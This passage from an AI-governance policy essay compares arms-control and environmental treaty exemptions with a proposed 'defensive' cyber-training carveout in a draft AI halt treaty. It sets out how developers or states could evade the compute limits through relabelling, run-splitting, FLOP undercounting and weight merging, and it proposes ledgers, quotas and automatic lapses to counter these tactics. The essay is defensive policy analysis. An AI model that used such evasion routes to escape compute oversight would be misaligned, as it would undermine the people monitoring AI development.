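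There is no publicly known case of a state building an arsenal through its declared protective facility, though most inspection reports are confidential. The serious violations happened outside these facilities. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international investigators later found that its air force had continued to use chemical weapons. Britain blamed Russia for poisoning a former spy in Salisbury in 2018 with a Novichok nerve agent, and Russia denied involvement. The attack required only a tiny amount, so the treaty's one-tonne limit would not have prevented it. Novichok agents were not on the treaty's list of the most dangerous chemicals until member states added them in 2019.

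#### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to hold germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The treaty gives no figures for those quantities, lists no facilities and has no inspectorate. Each state decides for itself what is justified. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself.

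The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of the three states that kept its official documents, but it then expanded its own biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation for medicines and vaccines, which became part of a secret effort employing tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other governments had no right to send inspectors.

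The Soviet Union hid the programme, so it did not openly rely on the exemption, but it could use the exemption as a cover story. Fermenters, freeze-dryers and stocks of dangerous bacteria are all used in vaccine work, so a foreigner who learned of them could not be sure what they were for. When British and American experts were allowed to visit some of the sites in 1991, their hosts described the work as defensive. The truth emerged mainly through defectors, beginning with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

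A state with honest intentions can also drift towards work that a treaty bans. In September 2001 American newspapers reported that the CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and tested it, without live germs, to learn how well it would spread them. Officials called the project defensive. Critics replied that the Biological Weapons Convention's exception for protective purposes covers germs and toxins but not the devices for delivering them. A company would face much the same dispute if it built a working attack on a power grid to find out how dangerous a flaw was.

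Negotiators spent years on an inspection system for the biological treaty, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its drug companies and defence laboratories. The objection had some force because bacteria multiply. A state that kept one legal vial could grow a military quantity in weeks, so a limit on quantity like the one for nerve agents would mean little. Inspections would still have made a programme as large as the Soviet one harder to run, because inspectors would have had the right to visit Biopreparat's factories and ask to see the records.

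Comparing the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions can't isolate the effect of inspection, because states negotiated the chemical treaty at the end of the Cold War, when they were more willing to accept inspectors, and the Soviet Union might have cheated on it too. But the biological treaty does show that a purpose clause without inspection can remain in force for about two decades while a state that helped draft it runs a huge weapons programme.

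### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1950s and 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig harbours and canals and to release natural gas. The devices needed for this work were, for practical purposes, bombs. States negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons without denying other countries these expected benefits.

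The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them "or other nuclear explosive devices", even for peaceful purposes. In return, Article V promised these states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. The nuclear powers would supply the explosions under international observation, at a price that excluded research and development costs, and the receiving states would never hold the devices.

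No state ever received a peaceful nuclear explosion under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear activities, drew up guidelines for providing such explosions, but demand disappeared. The United States carried out 27 tests of its own between 1961 and 1973, and some released natural gas that was too radioactive to sell. The Soviet Union carried out more than 100 explosions, the last in 1988. An exemption can also matter little because the promised benefit turns out to be small.

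India had not signed the treaty. On 18 May 1974 it set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would regard any nuclear explosion as a breach of their agreement. India replied that an explosion for peaceful purposes was a peaceful use.

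Canada and India disagreed about whether India's 1974 nuclear test broke its promise of peaceful use, and the word "peaceful" was too vague to settle the question. After the test, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control sales. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the scientific team, said publicly that the device had been a bomb, and India openly tested nuclear weapons the following year. The case shows the danger of transferring a dual-use capability in return for a promise about its purpose, since Canada could not take the plutonium back.

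The United States and the Soviet Union were more careful with each other. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, the equivalent of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Their 1976 treaty applied the same limit to each peaceful explosion, so neither side could test a larger weapon by calling it excavation. It also required them to exchange technical data, and to admit observers when a group of explosions exceeded 150 kilotons in total. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the last Soviet peaceful explosion.

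In the negotiations for a complete test ban in the 1990s, China wanted to keep an exemption for peaceful explosions. Most other states did not, because no one could design an explosion that gave engineers no knowledge useful for weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans weapons tests and "any other nuclear explosion". As a concession to China, it lets a review conference consider allowing peaceful explosions ten years after the treaty enters into force. They could be allowed only if all parties agreed and found a way to rule out military benefits. The treaty has not entered into force because the United States, China and several other states whose ratification is required have not ratified it.

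### The cases compared

| Exemption | Who judges | Quantity cap | Inspection | End date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific whaling | The government that issues the permit, with a court only if that government accepts one | Set by the same government | Outside scientists comment on the plans | None | Japan killed 17,637 whales, lost in court in 2014 and left in 2019 |
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | All parties, on experts' advice | Tonnes for each country and use | Reports on use and stocks | Each approval lapses | American tonnage fell from 9,553 to zero |
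| Methyl bromide, quarantine | Each government | None | Reports only | None | Roughly 10,000 tonnes a year |
| Chemical weapons, protection | States declare and inspectors check | One tonne per state | Regular, on site | None | No publicly known diversion from declared facilities |
| Biological weapons, protection | Each government | No figure | None | None | The Soviet weapons programme continued until about 1992 |
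| Peaceful nuclear explosions | The nuclear powers, under international observation | None in Article V, and 150 kilotons in the 1976 treaty | Promised observers | None until the 1996 ban | No service under Article V, and India used the label outside the treaty |

The exemptions that worked worst let users or their own governments decide whether a use qualified. Japan's government judged Japan's whalers, Soviet officials judged Soviet laboratories, and India decided what "peaceful" meant. Outsiders had a say over methyl bromide for farming and nerve agents for protection, and those two exemptions stayed within their limits. The rules don't explain all of this difference. A strawberry grower who wants methyl bromide has little reason to deceive a treaty body, whereas a general may think his country's survival depends on doing so. A defensive cyber licence would attract some applicants of both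 kinds.

Deadlines were rarer than limits on quantity. Of these exemptions, only the one for critical uses of methyl bromide expired regularly, and the judges in the whaling case criticised JARPA II for lacking a time frame with intermediate targets. Treaties in general seem to have weak provisions for ending. Finke examined nine arms-control and environmental agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, and found that none set criteria for when the whole treaty should end. Their provisions mostly cover withdrawal by a single state.

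Withdrawal rules also affect exemptions. Japan gave about six months' notice before it left the whaling convention, and Finke suggests a four-month notice period for an AI agreement. A state could obtain a licence, train its model, and then give notice. Once the notice period ended, the agreement would no longer cover a model that its licensing body had approved.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

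Whales and tonnes of methyl bromide can be counted, and each is used only once. A whaler who kills 333 whales has to kill more next year to stay in business, and a farmer who has released his methyl bromide has to ask for more, so a regulator can correct a mistake by refusing the next request. A licensee needs permission only once to obtain a model, and can then copy it as often as it likes. When the judges revoked Japan's permits, the remaining whales were safe from JARPA II, but revoking a training licence would not remove the weights of a model that had already been trained.

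A cap like the one-tonne limit on nerve agents would fail for AI models for the same reason. The limit works because a small quantity is enough for defence but not for war, and software has no such quantity. One copy of a strong vulnerability finder can serve a thousand defenders or, if stolen, any number of attackers who have the chips to run it. In this respect a model is more like a bacterium than a nerve agent, and states failed to agree on inspections for biological weapons.

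Inspectors could still count FLOP, chips and training runs, but because training methods keep improving, as Scher and colleagues warn, a fixed FLOP limit in a licence would allow more capable models every year. A tonne of methyl bromide, by contrast, does as much damage to the ozone layer today as it did in 1991.

The whaling judgment is also a poor guide to timing. The case took almost four years, and each season's catch took Japan months at sea, whereas a licensed training run could be over in six days. Judges could use the Court's test to decide whether to renew a licence, but someone would have to apply it to the design before the first run.

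Australia did not claim that JARPA II's planned catch would damage the whale stocks, so the Court could take its time. A licensed model that turned out to be capable of dangerous attacks, however, might do most of its damage before anyone filed a complaint.

A licensed AI model kept in one guarded building would be easier to monitor than whalers in a remote ocean or methyl bromide spread across thousands of farms. The licensee could serve defenders from that building, much as Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised other states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions while the nuclear powers kept the devices. However, no state ever used that arrangement under the treaty. The licensee would also have to guard the model for as long as it existed, whereas a bomb used for digging is destroyed when it explodes.

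## Writing a licence that does not empty the halt

The treaty exemptions that stayed small had numerical limits or dates, and the carveout clause in the draft AI treaty has neither. The Technical Body could approve any number of defensive runs, of any size and length. Developers could undo the halt without breaking a rule by relabelling general training as defensive, gaining general ability as a by-product, splitting a large run into many small ones, or using licensed work to keep staff, chips and methods ready for a quick return to full training. Governments could undo it too, by matching each licence a rival receives. Careful drafting can narrow all of these loopholes but probably can't close any of them.

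### A limit in FLOP, not in days

The amount of training a 90-day licence allows depends on the number of chips, so the short term alone does not make it cautious. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 chip trains at half its top speed, which comes to about 8.5 × 10^19 operations a day. A thousand H100s would have cost about $31 million in 2025.

| Time on 1,000 H100 chips | Total FLOP | Comparison |
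|---|---|---|
| 28 hours | 10^23 | The draft's limit for post-training |
| 12 days | 10^24 | The draft's limit for any training |
| 35 days | 3 × 10^24 | The compute behind DeepSeek-V3 |
| 90 days | 7.7 × 10^24 | 77 times the post-training limit |

A licence that set only an expiry date would therefore allow more than twice the compute used to train a model that was near the state of the art in 2025. The licence must also cap the number of operations and end when the licensee reaches that cap.

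The licence also has to define which computing counts toward a run's total. Article II of the draft counts either the operations actually performed or their equivalent in a standard number format, whichever is higher, so a licensee cannot shrink its total by using lower-precision numbers. The draft doesn't settle how to count the computing a model uses to attempt tasks during reinforcement learning. If the attempts took four-fifths of a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP and the licensee reported only the rest, the run would appear to use 10^23 FLOP and need no exemption. The count should include the attempts, the computing used by a frozen attacker model, and trial runs the licensee discards.

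### Ten small runs on one model

Suppose a developer post-trains the same model ten times in a row, using 9 × 10^22 FLOP each time. Each run stays under the limit of 10^23 FLOP, but together they use nine times the limit. On a thousand chips, the series takes ten and a half days.

The draft does not add these runs together. Article IV bans any single post-training run above the limit, and Article II defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, without explaining where one process ends and the next begins. An objecting government could argue that the developer had done one run with nine pauses, and the developer could reply that each run had its own data, code and approval. The closest thing to a rule against splitting is in Article VIII, which restricts research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". That wording covers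 inventing a new method, but it hardly applies to using an existing method ten times.

In practice the safeguard would be the American and Chinese inspectors, who must both approve each run because it is above 10^22 FLOP. An alert inspector would probably refuse the third or fourth run, but one whose own government had a similar series under way might approve it.

Training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that anyone may keep outside a monitored facility, could complete about 50 runs of just under 10^22 FLOP in a year. If all 50 were on one model, it would receive almost 5 × 10^23 FLOP of extra, unreported training. This gap matters less while small amounts of training produce weak results. In R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), Simon Mattias Koser, a co-founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, argues that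 small models cannot yet find vulnerabilities on their own but acknowledges that this could change.

A licence can close most of the gap by counting all training on the same weights together. For each licensed model, the licensing body would keep a ledger of the total compute used since the halt began to train that model and its ancestors, whoever carried out the training. The ledger must include parallel runs as well as successive ones, because developers can merge models by averaging their weights. A licensee could train ten copies on different kinds of software, using 9 × 10^22 FLOP for each, and then merge them. A ledger that followed only one line of descent would show 9 × 10^22 FLOP for the merged model instead of the correct total of 9 × 10^23.

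The ledger does not capture new models trained on a licensed model's answers. Such a model will pick up some of the licensed model's ability without containing any of its weights. The licence can forbid this kind of training, and records of who received the licensed model's output would help enforce the ban, but the records would not show what recipients did with it.

The ledger also limits each model but not the number of models. Twenty licences of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would total 10^25 FLOP, and twenty organisations would have weights to guard. If each had a 2 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft would be about 33 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for three licensees.

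The parties should therefore set a single yearly quota for all licences. A quota also gives each applicant a reason to point out weaknesses in its competitors' claims, because a licence for one leaves less for the others. Without a quota, every applicant gains from a generous licensing body, so they all have reason to lobby for generosity.

The quota should fall over time. If the compute needed for a given ability drops by a factor of three each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, then 5 × 10^23 FLOP in the third year would achieve what 4.5 × 10^24 achieved in the first. To keep capability constant, the parties would have to cut the quota to about 1.7 × 10^23 in the second year and 5.6 × 10^22 in the third. The draft's restrictions on research should slow the improvement in methods, and Article XIII lets the Technical Body test models from declared runs, so it could adjust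 the quota to the results. Nobody knows how large the first quota should be. Governments may also come to treat the quota as an allowance and use it up each year whether or not anyone needs a new model.

### Relabelled training

Companies can most easily relabel general training as defensive when the licensed category is broad. "Secure software development" could describe nearly all programming, so a company that wanted a better general coding model could put its whole training plan under that heading. The licence should list the permitted tasks and rewards, and the applicant should have to prove that each one serves software repair.

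Pre-approval with the burden of proof on the developer is an established idea. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that developers might have to submit a structured argument that a planned frontier run is acceptably safe, as nuclear power plant operators do. If the regulator is not convinced, the run doesn't go ahead. Belfield was writing about ordinary domestic regulation. The case for the same rule is stronger under a halt, where the default is that nobody trains.

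Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 organisations apply and six of them are relabelling. If the licensing body has to prove a label false before refusing, it might catch two of the six and grant 18 licences, four of them to relabellers. If applicants have to prove their case, the body might turn away five relabellers and four sincere applicants who could not document their plans well enough, and grant 11 licences, one of them to a relabeller. The stricter rule loses four good projects to stop three more bad ones. That would be a bad trade for most kinds of licence, but it is reasonable here because one good model can serve many defenders and nobody can reliably recall a bad one.

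The licensing body could also make the false label unprofitable by forbidding the licensee to sell the model, build it into other products, or use its output to train anything else. A company that only wanted a better general model would then have little reason to apply. This would not deter an applicant backed by a government, since an intelligence service does not care about lost sales.

### Spillover that adds up

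A licence that limits the gain from each training run still allows a large total gain if inspectors measure each run from the end of the previous one. With a limit of 4 points per run on a test of AI research, five renewals could add 20 points.

The licence should fix the baseline at the starting model's ability when the halt began, and keep it there through every renewal. This also makes small gains easier to detect. A 200-task test has a 10-point margin of error, so inspectors who compared each model only with the previous one would miss a gain of 3 points per run. After five such runs, a comparison with the original model would probably reveal the total gain of 15 points.

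A licensee that trains models to patch software may also discover a more efficient way to train any model. Article VIII treats this as restricted research, which the draft divides into prohibited and controlled work. A licensee's discoveries would fit the controlled category, which states must make available to the Technical Body for review. The licensing body could allow a new method for one licence only, without adding it to the whitelist that every developer may use. But the people who found the method would still know it, and they could take it to another employer or to a government.

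### When a rival matches each licence

A government that sees a rival train a strong vulnerability finder has good reason to want one of its own, even if it believes the rival's promises. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, called a similar problem with military AI a "prisoner's dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not holding back, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use* reports that only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in Spain in February 2026 signed a non-binding declaration on military AI, and that the United States and China did not sign.

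Matching can escalate quickly, even if each step looks reasonable next to the rival's last one. Suppose the first licence is for 5 × 10^23 FLOP and the two governments take turns issuing licences, each 20 per cent larger than the last to be safe. The tenth licence would be for about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, and the ten together would come to 1.3 × 10^25.

A shared quota would stop the escalation, because a matching licence would come out of the same total. If the quota were 10^24 FLOP a year, one licence of 5 × 10^23 FLOP for each side would use it up.

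Requiring the licensee to share fixes would weaken other governments' motive to match the licence with one of their own. The licensee would have to send every confirmed flaw to the people who can repair it, and the patches would have to reach users in all participating countries at the same time. A government that receives the patches gets most of the defensive benefit without training anything. It may still want its own model because it fears attacks that use the rival's model, and patches only partly reduce that fear. Custody of the weights and on-site inspectors would have to address the rest. A government that remained unconvinced might also match the licence in secret, which is worse than matching it openly.

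### Keeping a training operation in readiness

A licensed project needs people who can run large training jobs, chips wired together for training, and up-to-date methods. A company needs the same things to resume full training on the day the halt ends, and a state needs them to break out of the halt before then.

The chips are the easiest part to limit. The draft lets the Technical Body restrict the connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. A licensed cluster would need an exception, so it might be the only large cluster in the country that was ready to train. The licensing body should keep it as small as the job allows:

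chips needed = FLOP in the licence ÷ (8.5 × 10^19 × days)

A run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP spread over 90 days needs about 65 chips. If the licensee then broke the rules and kept training, it would take another 90 days to reach 10^24. A licensee with a thousand chips would finish the same run in six days and reach 10^24 six days after that. In practice the 90-day run would need more than 65 chips, because chips sit idle during reinforcement learning while test programs run, and a large model may not fit into the memory of so few. Even if a licensee had four times as many, inspectors would have about three weeks to notice and respond before it reached 10^24.

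Staff are harder to limit. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000. They also cite David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a huge compute budget. If a licensee hired 50 of those people, at least a third of the group would keep their skills current. The licence could cap the number of staff, but a developer would most want to preserve a small team of the best people anyway.

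There is a reasonable argument for letting these engineers work during a halt. One who patches software in front of foreign inspectors is probably less dangerous than an unemployed one approached by a secret project. In 1994 governments set up the International Science and Technology Center for a similar reason, to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects so that they would be less tempted to sell their skills elsewhere. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for monitoring researchers' employment.

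Expiry dates limit readiness, but they need to be set carefully. Finke points out that developers who expect an agreement to lapse can spend its last months preparing to expand, and that the end date gives everyone an occasion to press governments. Licences that all ended together would have the same effect. Staggered expiry dates would give licensees less reason to lobby together, but would make it harder for the licensing body to compare applicants for the quota. An annual round seems better as long as the quota is fixed, because applicants would be competing with each other.

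The licence should have separate expiry dates for training and for use. Permission to train might last 90 days or until the licensee has used its allotted FLOP. Permission to run the finished model might last a year, after which the two governments would destroy their halves of the encryption key unless they had agreed to renew it. Expiry dates would end a licence by default, whereas under the current draft a carveout stands until somebody acts against it, and the text does not make clear whether a member of the Executive Council could still veto one a year after the Technical Body granted it.

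Article XV requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing from the treaty and, during that year, to give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable under supervision. If the state complied, it would lose much of its readiness. Scher and colleagues suggest stronger guarantees, such as switches that would let each government permanently shut off the other's chips. Neither the switches nor the notice period would affect what the staff had learned.

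### Suspension without a vote

Article XI gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint from another party and five days to explain itself. These deadlines are short for diplomacy, but a thousand chips would reach the post-training limit in less than 36 hours and perform more than 4 × 10^23 FLOP in five days. Training should therefore stop before the explanation arrives.

The Technical Body's power to pause training is weaker than it looks, because any member of the Executive Council can veto the Technical Body's decisions, including orders to pause. Read literally, the draft would let the United States or China veto a pause in training by a licensee from its own country.

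The licence could avoid the problem by lapsing automatically if, for example, the ledger did not match the chips' records, an inspector could not get in, or the model reached a system outside its test environment. The lapse would not require an official decision that could be vetoed. Restarting would follow the same steps as after an inspector's stop.

Automatic rules can be abused. Finke warns that if relaxing a halt depended on an absence of AI incidents, somebody who wanted the halt to continue could cause one. A rival intelligence service could also tamper with a licensee's records to stop its run. The suspension should therefore be short at first, with the weights and records preserved, and become permanent only after somebody has established what happened. A rival could still delay a licensed run by a few days at a time, which seems tolerable.

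### Four ways to organise licensing

The clauses above would work differently depending on who grants the licence. Nobody has tried any of the following designs, so the table entries are judgements.

| Design | Defensive gain | How easily others can check it | Risk of eroding the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Only what existing models and small post-training runs can provide | Easiest, since any larger run is a violation | Low, unless a wave of attacks drives a state to cheat or leave |
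| National licences | Fast, and possibly the largest | Hard, because the state that grants the licence controls access | High, through lenient judging and matching |
| Joint approval by rival states | Anything from nothing to moderate | Good, with both sides' inspectors on site | Low if each licence stands on its merits, higher if states trade them |
| One international facility | Large for software that many countries use, small for secret systems | Good, with one site and one ledger | Fairly low, mainly from theft or expansion of the facility |

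#### No exemption

The best case for no exemption is that defenders would lose little. They could still run every existing model, build better software around it, and post-train it with up to 10^23 FLOP under inspection. The rule would also be easy to understand. Nobody would have to judge an applicant's purpose, and no licensees would have a stake in the rules. Finke notes that some actors may work to keep a halt in place even when safe development is possible. A company with the only licence to train would be an obvious example, since the halt would protect it from competition.

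The design fails if attackers improve much faster than expected. If a government's hospitals and power stations were under attack and its engineers believed a larger training run would help, it would have no lawful way to try one. It might then train in secret or leave the treaty, and either would do more damage than a licence would.

#### National licences

National licences are the quickest to grant and the easiest to keep secret. A government could let its licensee examine military networks or power grid control systems that it would never show to foreign inspectors. Article VII of the draft partly accommodates this by allowing more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners at sensitive sites. Ferren makes a related case for distributing models quickly. He argues for giving strong cyber tools to as many defenders as possible, even if some malicious actors also get access,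 because adversaries will eventually have such tools anyway.

The American arrangements of 2026 are far from what a national licensing system would need. According to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), the order of 2 June states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models, so Congress would probably have to create that power. The order also gives the director of the National Security Agency the final decision on which models the framework covers. The agency also spies on foreign computer networks, so Chinese officials would hardly trust its view of what counts as defensive.

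Other countries would also find national licences hard to check. A challenge inspection, the draft's way of investigating a suspected site, needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own licensee. National rules do not reach developers abroad. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that in August the White House told American companies that its testing programme would not cover their Chinese rivals' open-weight models.

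Belfield's proposals suggest a stronger version. An international agency would check each country's licensing system, and countries without its certificate could not import advanced chips. This would give most countries a good reason to comply. The United States and China, whose licences matter most, would have less reason to, because US companies design most of the chips and China is building its own supply chain.

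#### Joint approval

The draft treaty works this way, giving the United States and China two chances each to block a run, first by vetoing the carveout and then through their inspectors. The best case for this design is that any approved licence would be credible. A rival that had read the training code, put an inspector in the building and still agreed would have little reason to match the licence. Applicants would also learn to propose projects that the other side could accept, such as repairing the Linux kernel.

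A government gains little by approving a rival's licence. Suppose a licence is worth 5 units to the country whose company holds it and reduces the rival's security by 2 units. The rival loses 2 by agreeing and nothing by refusing, so it refuses. The first country treats the rival's applications the same way, so neither country approves a licence, however good it is.

The two governments can escape by each approving one of the other's licences, so that each gains 5 and loses 2. But the same trade can get bad licences approved. If a licence is worth only 2.5 to its holder, a swap still leaves each side 0.5 ahead. Suppose that other countries also lose 1 unit per licence, because a thief might use the model against them. The two governments then gain 1 between them while everyone else loses 2. Those other countries have no vote unless they sit on the Executive Council.

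Shared fixes are a better solution. If the rival receives patches worth 3 units to it, agreeing to a single licence leaves it 1 unit ahead and nobody has to trade. The licensing body could also reject weak applications on technical grounds before any government sees them, so that governments could trade only among sound ones. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen subset of the parties might be enough to relax a halt. A similar rule for licences could stop one government from blocking every licence, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let others approve its rival's training over its objection.

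Joint checks are fragile even between allies. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a newspaper report that the Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, then reversed itself. A licence that depended on cooperation between Chinese and American officials could stop at any time for reasons unrelated to the model.

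#### One international facility

The fourth design replaces licensees with a single facility that trains one defensive model, keeps the weights, and sends its findings to everyone. No country would have its own model for others to match, and inspectors would have only one cluster, one ledger and one set of weights to watch. American and Chinese staff would work together and could report on each other. The facility would not need to make a profit, which removes the commercial reason for relabelling.

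The usual objections to a global AI project are weaker for a facility that only repaired software. Finke thinks that a global frontier AI project would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation, that it could become powerful compared with a single member state, and that any state whose membership was compulsory could use this as leverage. A software repair facility would be far smaller. At 2025 prices, 65 H100 chips cost about $2 million, and a thousand would cost less than many government buildings. Scher and colleagues already expect states to build joint measures for protecting critical infrastructure during a halt, though they do not propose a facility like this one.

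Belfield argues that a joint project could be more secure, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than projects run by large companies or single states. He proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, in which agreements with adversaries are the last of five phases. A defensive facility under a halt would have to start with those agreements, because a facility that belonged to one side would look to the other like a national licence.

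The founders would have to agree on a starting model. No company would want to give its best weights to a facility with many foreign staff, but the facility could start from a model whose weights are already published. Several of the strongest such models are Chinese, and American officials might worry about hidden flaws in them, though they could at least examine the weights first.

They would also have to choose where to put the facility. Scher and colleagues mention moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could seize or destroy it if a party withdrew. That would suit a shared facility well. Security would be a constant problem, because the facility would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, including some on its own staff. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had yet reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company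 could probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. A facility that both superpowers wanted to steal from would need the fifth.

### Why governments may keep the flaws

The best version of almost every design includes shared fixes, so much depends on whether governments would share them. Intelligence services use unpatched flaws to break into foreign systems, and a government that hands over a flaw loses it as a tool. Under the draft treaty, states would check on each other partly through cyber capabilities and could, as a last resort, sabotage forbidden projects through cyber operations. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the program that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, as a precedent. A government that took enforcing the halt seriously could argue that it needed to keep some flaws for that purpose.

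The text could produce a dispute about patching. Article X forbids parties to interfere with each other's technical means of verification, which by definition include cyber capabilities. If one government was watching another's data centres through a software vulnerability and a shared patch closed it, the watching government might complain of interference. That would be a bad reading of the clause, and drafters could rule it out in one sentence.

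Some reasons for secrecy are defensive. A country that reveals a flaw in its railway signalling before repairing it shows its rivals where to strike. Intelligence services also commonly forbid passing on shared information without the supplier's consent, so an agency might withhold a flaw it learned about from an ally. And a company may not want a foreign inspector to read its code, though the facility would have to read the code to repair it.

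Whether it pays to keep a flaw depends on the chance that somebody else will find it. Let q be the chance that a rival finds the flaw within a year, A the value to the government of using it in an attack, and H the harm the rival could do with it. Roughly, keeping the flaw is worthwhile only if

(1 − q) × A > q × H

If the attack is worth 2 units and the harm would be 3, the government should keep the flaw secret while q is below 0.4 and disclose it when q is higher. AI probably raises q, as the near-simultaneous discoveries of the PHP flaws suggest. As more people run strong models over the same code, fewer flaws will stay secret for long, and a government that cares about its own hospitals should become more willing to disclose them.

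The argument works best for software that everyone uses. For a system that only the rival uses, H is close to zero, and a government has no selfish reason to reveal the flaw. A realistic clause would require licensees to share every flaw in widely used software and let each country handle its own specialised systems. The treaty should list the widely used software by name, because governments deciding case by case would tend to classify software as specialised when it contained their most useful flaws.

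The American government has begun to build part of a system for sharing fixes. The June order calls for a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them, decide which to repair first and distribute the patches. It is a national body, and nothing in Mondaq's account suggests that it would send fixes to Beijing. But an international version would need to do the same four jobs, and it could start with the list of shared software.
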